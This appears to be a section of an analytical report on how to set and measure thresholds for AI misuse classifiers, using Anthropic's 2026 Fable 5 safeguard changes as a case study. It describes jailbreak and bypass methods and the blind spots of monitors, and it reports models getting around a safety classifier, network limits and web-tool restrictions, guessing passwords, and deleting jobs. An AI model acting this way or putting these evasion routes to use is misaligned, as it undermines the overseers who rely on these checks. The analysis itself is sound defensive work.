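Every method so far either needs or implies a value for K, and no AI company appears to have published one for a catastrophe. Anthropic never stated K for Claude Fable 5, but between June and November 2026 it changed the model's safeguards several times and gave most of its reasons. Those decisions give some idea of which parts of K a company can estimate.

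### From launch to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At launch, Anthropic said it was no longer sure this was enough, because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and the models had become much better at real science. For example, Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy, and the same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, along with requests its classifiers flagged as related to cyberattacks. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

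Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests that its classifiers block on purpose even though they have only a small chance of being harmful. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A low threshold for blocking produces such a margin. At K = 9,999, it would include every request with a chance of harm between one in 10,000 and one in two.

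The margin also protects against jailbreaks, since a minor jailbreak may only unblock requests inside the margin. If a disguise makes an attack look 100 times less likely to be harmful, then to catch the attack the company needs a cutoff about 100 times lower than for undisguised requests.

On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, many of whom already found the safeguards too broad. Anthropic then trained a new classifier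 to block the technique, and access returned on July 1.

| 2026 | Change | Effect on false alarms | Published evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with most biology blocked | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of bounty testing |
| June 30 | New cyber classifier | More flags on routine coding | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
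| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | "Would still generally trigger" for harmful content |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches with revised cyber safeguards | Fewer than Fable 5 had at launch | Top score on a recall test; about as resistant to an automated attacker as Fable 5 |

The August announcement doesn't include a miss rate. The 99% figure from June is a kind of miss rate, but it covers only one technique that Anthropic already knew about.

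Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. Its cyber classifiers have a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, which fits the cost rule's recommendation for when a miss becomes more dangerous. But they now let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, while still blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to want. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong safeguards in both areas, and that the company has expanded the programs through which vetted organizations can use Mythos instead.

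### Compared with what?

Critics had good reason to complain about the first version. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model's, citing the question "What is protein?" as an example. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities in few hands slows scientific progress and harms humanity overall.

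Professionals lost the most. In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, though it also reported that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of the company's own drug design work about tenfold. Security researchers could not use Fable 5 for routine penetration testing or bug bounties. Blocking them can leave a vulnerability open for an attacker to find, so some of the same damage appears on both sides of the cost ratio.

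The safeguards also affected people who were doing neither biology nor security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The cyber safeguards caused the gap, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Anthropic's defense is that the alternative was to hold Fable back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. A false alarm does very little harm compared with no release, because a virologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 could already use that model. People in the other 95% of sessions got a better one. But if Fable could have been released with a precise classifier, the same false alarm deprives the virologist of everything Fable would have added.

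Both comparisons are legitimate. The first supports releasing the model in June, while the second measures the value of a better classifier, and so how hard Anthropic should have worked on one before and after the launch. Anthropic took about two months to produce the narrower biology classifier, so waiting for it would have kept Fable from everyone for that long. The "no release" defense also gets weaker with time, because once a better classifier exists, the company no longer has to choose between releasing the model with a crude one and not releasing it.

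### How a fallback changes K

Anthropic called a fallback to Opus "a far better experience" than a refusal. A fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, which raises K and justifies a lower threshold. But it also makes a hit less useful, because an attacker who triggers the classifier still gets an answer from the weaker model.

Let u be the share of Fable's usefulness to harmless users that the fallback model keeps, and h the share of its usefulness to attackers. Switching from refusals to fallbacks multiplies K by

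(1 − h)/(1 − u).

If Opus is 80% as useful as Fable to an ordinary user but only 10% as useful to an attacker, K rises by a factor of 4.5. If the two percentages are equal, K stays the same. A good fallback model is therefore weak specifically in the dangerous area.

Some evidence suggests that h is well above zero. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. But in four sessions, its testers got one by combining harmless-looking pieces from Fable with the work of a less capable model.

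*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology test in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. If flagged requests went to Opus 5.5 instead, and it had no safeguards of its own, an attacker who triggered the classifier might keep more than half of the time saved.

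The user also has to know about the fallback. At first, Fable 5 gave less effective help with some requests about developing frontier language models, without telling users. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. But each invisible false alarm does much more harm, because the user may rely on the worse answer and everyone else has to wonder whether their answers are affected. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible cyber and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and objected to the hidden ones. Anthropic made the hidden filters visible within days.

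### How verified access changes the base rate

Anthropic's Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs check who a user is before relaxing the safeguards. In a calculation that weighs misses against false alarms, this splits users into two populations with different base rates of misuse.

Suppose Fable receives a million virology questions from unverified users, 900,000 of them from professionals and 10 from people who want a weapon. At K = 9,999, the company should flag any question that a harmful user is at least 10 times as likely to ask as a harmless user. Once the professionals are verified and move to their own program, the base rate among the other 100,000 questions is 10 times as high, and the required likelihood ratio falls to 1. The company should then flag even a question that is no more suspicious than the average virology question. If the base rate among verified users is one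 in 10 million, the company should flag their questions only at a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 or more.

So verification justifies looser rules for people inside the program and stricter ones for everyone else, including amateurs and students with good reasons to ask. The base rate inside the program also depends on how hard it is to get in. If attackers can borrow or steal a verified account, looser rules inside the program give them more reason to do so.

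K may also differ between the groups. A false alarm does more harm to a drug developer than to a curious student, which lowers K for verified users. But a trained virologist who did want to build a weapon would be much more likely to succeed, which raises K.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks. This reduces the harm from misses that Anthropic discovers in time to act on. It helps against a hacking campaign that takes weeks, but does little once someone has copied down a recipe.

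### Better classifier or different threshold?

Moving a threshold trades false alarms against misses, while a better classifier can reduce both. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks could have come from either, or from a change in the rules. Anthropic rewrote the rules for which biology requests the classifier should flag, exempted harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. Some requests that were correctly flagged under the old rules are now correctly let through.

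Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell whether the change was worth it. Suppose the old classifier caused 100,000 biology fallbacks for every 10 truly dangerous requests, and the new one causes 15,000. If K is 100,000, avoiding 85,000 false alarms offsets 0.85 extra misses, so the new classifier is better as long as its recall has fallen by less than 8.5 percentage points. If K is a million, recall can fall by only 0.85 points. The phrase "would still generally trigger" is compatible with a drop of either size.

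The evidence for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers is better. Anthropic tested them on purely defensive tasks, such as patching known flaws, which it had never intended to block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 had, and Anthropic credits its revised rules with making this possible. An automated attacker, which got 400 calls to the model and could rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it, did about equally well against both models. Fewer false alarms with similar resistance to attack suggest that Anthropic did more than raise the threshold, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the new rules rather than a better classifier. The recall test adds little, because Fable 5.1 got the top score and the test can't show how much room for error remains.

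### Pricing one miss

A pandemic might kill millions of people, but a missed request is not a pandemic. Most people who ask for dangerous information never try to use it, most who try will fail, and some who succeed would have managed without the AI. So the cost of a miss is its expected harm, the harm of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this one answer causes it:

K = (chance that one miss causes a catastrophe × harm of the catastrophe) / cost of one false alarm.

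The table gives two sets of assumptions. They are invented, but neither is absurd. It values a life at $10 million.

| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one miss causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Harm of the catastrophe | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm of one miss | $10 million | $100,000 |
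| Cost of one false alarm | $1 | $10 |
| K | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Cost threshold | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The two columns differ by only a factor of 10 on each assumption, but their values of K differ by a factor of 1,000. The gap could easily be wider, since a false alarm that delays a drug discovery team for a day might cost $1,000, and experts could disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance that a single answer matters.

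That chance is the hardest number to find evidence for. The tests of Mythos 5.2 measured how many days the model saved, and in one scenario 13 of 16 participants thought the task would be impossible within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both results help show how dangerous an answer is, but neither can be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

K also depends on what counts as a harmful request. Suppose that only one in 1,000 requests that break a company's rules comes from someone really trying to build a weapon. If the company counts every violation as harmful, π is 1,000 times as high as if it counts only the requests from weapon builders, but the average miss is only a thousandth as bad. The product of π and K, which determines how the expected harm compares with the burden of false alarms, stays about the same. People who define harmful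 requests differently can therefore agree about the expected harm while quoting values of K that differ by a factor of 1,000, and they can disagree about it even if they quote the same K.

The harm also isn't always proportional to the number of misses. In the earlier example from Clymer and colleagues, a novice needed 60 answers for a 10% chance of building a weapon. Sixty people who each get one answer are much less dangerous than one person who gets all 60, though both cases count as 60 misses.

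### Misses of different severity

Even within one area, some misses are far worse than others. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it works for
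- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

If each step is five times as serious as the last, a level 4 jailbreak is 125 times as bad as a level 1. If each step is ten times as serious, it is 1,000 times as bad. Suppose steps are tenfold and a classifier has 1,000 misses, of which 990 are at level 1, nine at level 3 and one at level 4. That one miss accounts for about a third of the total harm. A single K applied to all 1,000 would average this away, and an improvement that removed 500 of the mildest misses would look far better than one that removed the worst. (The scale rates jailbreak methods, not individual answers, so this stretches it somewhat.)

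The scale also makes severity depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, this would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output scores zero. K for a given kind of request should therefore fall as other models catch up, and a threshold that was right at launch can be much too strict a year later.

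According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon reported was near the bottom of this scale. Eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government considered the same bypass much more serious and restricted both models because of it.

### Choosing without a number

If nobody can state K to within a factor of 1,000, a company can still ask whether the disagreement affects what it should do. The simplified traffic from the section on fixed false-alarm rates had four kinds of exchange, with 10 harmful ones in 10 million. The table shows how many extra false alarms the company would accept for each extra catch as it blocks more kinds:

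| Also block | Extra false alarms | Extra catches | Worthwhile if K is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen protocols | 2,000 | 4 | 500 |
| Encoded text | 6,000 | 3 | 2,000 |
| General virology | 40,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Everything else | 9,952,000 | 1 | about 10 million |

For any K between 20,000 and 10 million, the best policy is to block all virology questions and let everything else through. That range includes most of the thousandfold gap between the two estimates. At the lower estimate of 10,000, it would be better to let general virology questions through too. At the higher estimate of 10 million, blocking everything, which amounts to not releasing the model, would be about equally good.

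People who can't say how many false alarms equal one miss (K) may still be able to say whether letting one such request through is worse than sending 20,000 virology questions to a weaker model. Comparing break-even points requires only that easier judgment. When there are too many options to list, a bounded score over a range of thresholds serves the same purpose. The method fails if the range of plausible K includes values on both sides of a break-even point, as it does here for someone who can't rule out 10,000. The company then has to refine its estimates or improve the classifier.

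With a fixed false-alarm budget, developers can put off deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, at least for a while. It also pushes engineers to improve the classifier instead of blocking more. But Anthropic's budget did not stay fixed. Earlier in 2026 its researchers were setting thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations, while Fable 5 launched with fallbacks in up to 5% of sessions. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Fable's classifiers cover more topics and a session can contain many exchanges. Still, the company accepted far more flags when the model became more dangerous and a flag no longer meant a refusal, so the budget evidently depended on some judgment about how bad misses and false alarms are.

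The third option is to infer K from past decisions, since each operating point implies a value for it. Fable's history shows how this can mislead. On June 30 Anthropic accepted more false alarms on routine coding in order to block a technique that, by its own account, gave attackers nothing new. That would have been a bad trade if K measured only harm to the world, but the miss had also left Anthropic without its best model for almost three weeks, and the new classifier helped to get the model back. A K inferred from this decision would reflect how much a miss hurts a company that a regulator is watching, which may be much more or much less than it hurts the public.

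The June 9 launch is equally hard to interpret, because Anthropic's alternative to a broad classifier was no release, rather than a narrow classifier. Implied values of K are more useful for finding inconsistencies. If a company's threshold for virology implies a K of a million and its threshold for toxins implies a K of 1,000, it should be able to explain why missing a virology request is 1,000 times as bad as missing a toxins request.

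## Can error rates this small be measured?

The comparisons so far treat recall and the false positive rate as known. In practice, a company has to estimate both from a limited number of test cases, and smaller error rates take more cases to confirm.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on n independent test cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

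(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Cases needed if there are no errors |
|---|---|
| False positive rate below 0.1% | 3,000 harmless |
| False positive rate below 0.01% | 30,000 harmless |
| Miss rate below 5% | 60 harmful |
| Miss rate below 1% | 300 harmful |
| Miss rate below 0.1% | 3,000 harmful |

These numbers are minimums because they assume no errors. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and ten raise it to about 17/n. A classifier with an actual false positive rate of 0.005% has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 30,000 harmless cases, so the test would usually fail to show that the classifier's rate is below 0.01%. With 195,000 cases, it could raise up to 12 false alarms and still pass, and would have about an 81% chance of passing.

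A large AI company can easily collect 195,000 harmless exchanges. But if one exchange in a million is harmful, it takes about 300 million exchanges to get 300 harmful ones, and someone has to recognize them. Anthropic tested the Claude Code classifier on 52 real dangerous actions, and it missed 17% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Suppose a test set has 300 harmful prompts made with 20 attack methods, and each method either always works or never does. If the classifier catches all 300, this shows only that fewer than about 14% of such methods get past it. The rates at which red-teamers find vulnerabilities are uncertain for the same reason.

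### Flag rate and recall

A company always knows what share of its traffic the classifier flags:

flag rate = recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π).

If the base rate π is one in a million, correct flags make up at most 0.0001% of traffic, so the flag rate is almost the same as the false positive rate. Anthropic's two-stage weapons classifier flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which was a good estimate of its false positive rate but almost no evidence about its recall. In 10 million exchanges with 10 harmful ones, going from zero recall to perfect recall would add 10 flags to about 5,000, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 70.

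The flag rate can't reveal the base rate either. All of these situations produce a flag rate of 0.1% in 10 million exchanges:

| Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1000% | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.0905% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.0990% | 900 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 0.0750% | 2,500 |

If the company knew the other rates, it could solve the equation for the base rate:

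π = (flag rate − false positive rate)/(recall − false positive rate).

But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, the flag rate and the false positive rate. With a flag rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 0.1% implies that no exchanges are harmful, while 0.09% implies that about one in 9,500 is. To detect a base rate of one in a million this way, the company would have to know the false positive rate to within about 0.0001 percentage points.

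Reviewing the flagged exchanges shows how many are actually harmful. Dividing that number by total traffic gives recall × π, where π is the fraction of traffic that is harmful, but it doesn't give recall or π separately. Ten confirmed hits could be 10 out of 10 harmful exchanges or 10 out of 1,000. If hits fall by half, there may be fewer attackers, or the attackers may have found a way past the classifier.

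### Label errors

Even a large test set can give a badly wrong recall if some of its labels are wrong. Suppose 0.01% of cases are truly harmful, and labelers wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. A million cases then contain 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones labeled harmful. A perfect detector flags only the 100 truly harmful cases, but about 1,100 are labeled harmful, so its recall appears to be 9%. For a perfect detector to show 90% recall, labelers could mislabel only about one in 90,000 harmless cases.

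Labeling mistakes can give a worse detector a better score. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful cases, and labelers also mark 900 harmless cases as harmful. A detector that flags only the 100 harmful cases would show a recall of 10%, while one that also repeats half of the labelers' mistakes would show 55%. This is a risk whenever training and test labels come from the same process, as they did for Reflection AI's Iris probe.

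Label errors can also make recall look too high. If a detector catches 80 of 100 attacks and the labelers miss the same 20 it does, its measured recall is 100%.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, measured how often labelers disagree. Human annotators and language models labeled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, using detailed definitions of each kind of harm. The definition of harassment alone is over 300 lines long. The table shows how often three raters failed to agree on whether a conversation showed harmful intent:

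| Category | Three people | Three language models |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Nonviolent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

Some of the human errors were systematic. Annotators put conversations in a neighboring category or reacted to alarming words, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

Ordinary traffic is easier to label. On real conversations from WildChat, pairs of models disagreed on 0.2% to 6.6% of cases when they had only a one-paragraph definition. With the detailed definitions, frontier models disagreed on less than 0.3%, but 0.3% is still 30 times a base rate of 0.01%. Disagreement is also only a rough guide to error, because two models can agree on the wrong answer. The study didn't cover biological weapons, which may be easier or harder to define than harassment.

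A company can ask experts to recheck every apparent miss, about 1,000 cases in the first example. It should also recheck some cases where the detector and the labels agree, because those cases include any mistakes the two share.

### From messages to sessions

Many classifiers check each message, but a user is more likely to care whether a whole session goes uninterrupted. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% per message, and a session has 50 messages with independent false alarms. The chance of at least one false alarm is

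1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%,

so about one harmless session in 20 is interrupted.

If false alarms aren't independent, Gao's bounds imply that the rate per session could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. The rate is near the bottom of that range if the same few sessions trigger the classifier repeatedly. In that case, a virologist might find the system unusable while most people never notice it.

To keep false alarms to 0.1% of 50-message sessions, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 50,000 messages if messages were independent. Showing this would take about 150,000 messages without a false alarm. The company could instead test 3,000 whole sessions, which requires no assumption about how the messages within a session are related.

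Recall over a whole attack also depends on whether the classifier's misses are independent. Suppose an attack takes ten harmful messages and the classifier catches half of all harmful messages. If its misses are independent, it catches at least one message in 99.9% of attacks. If a disguise hides either all ten messages or none, the classifier catches only half of the attacks.

### Four probes that failed as alarms

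Gao tested whether monitors with a good AUROC also work as alarms with a fixed false-alarm limit. The study covers four quite different prediction tasks:

| Dataset | What the monitor predicts | What counts as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether an input is high-stakes | One input |
| LASR | Whether a small Llama model will refuse | One request |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey instructions planted in its data | Ten attempts at one task |
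| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent's task will fail | One task template |

For each task, Gao compared a monitor that uses only visible information, a probe that reads the model's activations, and a combination of the two. The alarm then had to pass three main tests. First, there had to be enough independent harmless cases to set a threshold with 95% confidence. By the exact version of the 3/n rule, that means 59 cases for a 5% limit on false alarms and 29 for a 10% limit. Second, recall had to be at least 80% at both limits. Third, the false-alarm rate on new data had to stay within the limit.

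None of the four combined monitors passed:

| Dataset | AUROC | Recall at 5% limit | Recall at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Models Under Pressure and LASR failed for different reasons. Models Under Pressure had only 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold. To be confident that the false-alarm rate would stay below 5%, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among them, and the actual rate was 0.7%. More harmless cases might have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall. LASR had 372 harmless cases, so its low recall at the 5% limit was mainly due to overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless cases.

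At the 10% limit, false-alarm rates on AgentDojo were about twice as high as intended. If the test data had resembled the data used to set the threshold, the probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of a result this bad. The rates also varied widely between applications. At the 5% limit, the monitor based on visible information flagged 14% of harmless cases involving the chat program Slack, compared with 2.7% of harmless cases overall.

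ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless task templates, too few to set a threshold for either limit, so the system raised no alarms. Gao treats the resulting false positive rate of zero as a failure to produce an alarm rather than a success.

Recall also depended on how a case was defined. In AgentDojo, the monitor based on visible information had a recall of 36% at the 5% limit when each case was a single attempt, but only 5% when each case was ten attempts. With ten harmless attempts in a case, a monitor has ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the threshold has to be higher.

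Ranking monitors by AUROC can also put the wrong one first. When Gao retrained the LASR probe to focus on false positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% limit, recall rose from 78% to 81%, and the false positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit lowered recall from 72% to 57%.

In the study, adding activations to the visible information raised recall at the 5% limit by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and 11 on LASR. Gao concludes that activations help with prediction on those two datasets, but that none of the four datasets supports a claim to have a working alarm.

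The 80% requirement is a judgment call, and AgentDojo had 38 harmful cases, below the planned minimum of 40. But the limits of 5% and 10% are far looser than the 0.1% Anthropic has used for weapons classifiers. Certifying a threshold at 0.1% would take about eight times as many harmless cases as the largest of the four datasets had.

### Rule-breaking by Claude Opus 5

Companies also use imperfect detectors to estimate how often their own models misbehave. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Opus 5, including some test runs, and reported the results in July 2026. Opus 5 or an earlier version of it tried to get around a safety classifier or a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. In one case, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change, so the model ran the classifier itself to find out what had triggered it.

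Attempts to get into a service illegitimately were even rarer. One early version of the model guessed common passwords after the service accidentally logged it out. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, and that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic evasion of oversight.

A rate just below 0.01% would still mean almost 1,000 attempts in 10 million completions. It also leaves out whatever the monitor missed. If all the reported cases are real, then

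true rate = reported rate / monitor's recall.

The Opus 5 results don't come with a recall figure. But they refer to a monitoring system that Anthropic had described in April, when it was monitoring Claude Mythos Preview. Its recall varied enormously with the test. The last column shows what a reported rate of 0.01% would mean in each case:

| Test of the monitors | Recall | True rate if the reported rate is 0.01% |
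|---|---|---|
| Secret side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a sabotage test | 97% | 0.010% |
| Artificial examples of a misaligned model's reasoning | 72% | 0.014% |
| Hard cases in the middle of very long harmless transcripts | 32% | 0.031% |
| Best attack strategy found by a human tester | About 0% | Unknown |

Anthropic considers the third test less realistic because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long transcript. It also thinks the model is unlikely to find the best attack strategy by itself. The correction is therefore probably small for rule-breaking that the model makes little effort to hide, but nobody knows how large it is for deliberate evasion.

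These figures also cover only the first stage of monitoring. A second stage discards 95% of the flags from one of the two monitors, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week from both. When Anthropic added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, the second stage kept four of them. With only five cases, its true recall could be from 28% to 99%. If the first stage caught 90% of cases and the second kept 80% of those, overall recall would be 72%. In two real incidents, the first stage flagged Mythos Preview for accidentally deleting large numbers of computing jobs, but the flags never reached a researcher.

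The monitor's recall matters even when the monitor finds nothing. After n completions without a finding, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/(n × recall). With a million completions and a recall of 72%, that is about one in 240,000. The monitor's recall might be close to zero for some kinds of evasion, and then finding nothing puts almost no limit on their true rate.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its web tool, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It presents these as the cases found to date, so later searches could turn up more.

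### Traffic that nobody screens

A classifier can't catch an exchange that never reaches it, so

overall recall = share of harmful exchanges screened × recall on those exchanges.

If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it screens but a tenth of them bypass it, overall recall is 85.5%.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so the problem did not appear in the company's usual statistics.

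Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to scan everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic reviewed the remaining 62 by hand and found no misuse that had given an attacker usable help.

This is reassuring, but the upper bound given by the 3/n rule depends heavily on the assumptions. With no harmful cases in 133 million exchanges, the bound is one in 44 million, provided that the exchanges are independent and the scan catches every harmful case. Counting people instead of exchanges gives a bound of about one in 17,000 people. If the scan caught only half of the harmful cases, both bounds double.

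A company also can't assume that attackers are spread evenly over its traffic. According to Constantin, Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors. The classifiers had zero recall against an attacker who knew about the gap.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the main concern is the likelihood of similar gaps elsewhere. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, Mowshowitz would think there was a good chance they had bypassed the classifiers rather than found a jailbreak.

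Coverage of the models' own behavior is incomplete too. As of April, one of Anthropic's two main monitors read a random 25% of the actions in the most common agent tools, plus anything the other monitor flagged. If an agent misbehaves in ten separate actions, the random sample has a 94% chance of including at least one. If it misbehaves only once, the chance is 25%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

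Searches of old records can also miss incidents. When Anthropic looked for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had reached real outside systems, its first search missed a set of transcripts. In August, the company discovered those transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

### Partial remedies

A company that has too few real harmful cases can make artificial ones. Testing a classifier on them gives a direct estimate of recall, but only for attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's monitor caught 72% of one artificial set and 96% of another, so the choice of examples can matter more than how many there are. Examples from many attack methods are more informative than many versions of one method.

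Sending artificial cases through the live system, as Anthropic did with its five transcripts, tests the classifier and also shows whether the system screens the traffic, records the flag and brings it to someone's attention. A few obvious test cases sent through the contractor platforms in May 2025 would probably have revealed that the classifiers weren't blocking anything.

Another remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged traffic. This doesn't require guessing what attacks look like, but it assumes reviewers can recognize harm. Anthropic's staff did something similar for the models that monitor training and score behavioral tests. They spent tens of hours reading transcripts, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that don't rely on a model's scores. They did not see many important cases that the models had missed.

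Random audits work well for fairly common failures, but not for very rare ones. In the example of 10 million exchanges, the classifier misses 0.5 harmful exchanges on average. A random audit of 100,000 unflagged exchanges would have about a 0.5% chance of including a miss. If reviewers wrongly called 0.1% of harmless exchanges harmful, they would report about 100 misses that weren't real.

Importance sampling makes the audit more efficient. Reviewers check suspicious cases more often, then weight each case to correct for this. A case that had a one in 100 chance of being reviewed counts as 100 cases. Berlin and Swanda used this method in their WildChat test. For each category, they sampled 200 conversations that their system flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it classified as harmless, then reweighted the results to match real traffic.

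Suppose a company reviews all 10,000 exchanges just below its threshold and a random 10,000 of the other 9.98 million unflagged exchanges. Reviewers find four harmful exchanges in the first group and none in the random sample. The best estimate is four misses in total, but by the 3/n rule, the 9.98 million could still contain up to about 3,000. A single harmful exchange in the random sample would have added 998 to the estimate.

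Importance sampling works only if the suspicion scores are good at identifying likely misses. A jailbreak that leads the classifier to score an exchange as almost certainly harmless puts that exchange in the group that reviewers sample least. Choosing cases with a second, very different detector can help, as long as the same jailbreak doesn't evade both. Every exchange also needs some chance of selection, so the company has to draw the sample from complete records of its traffic instead of from the classifier's logs.
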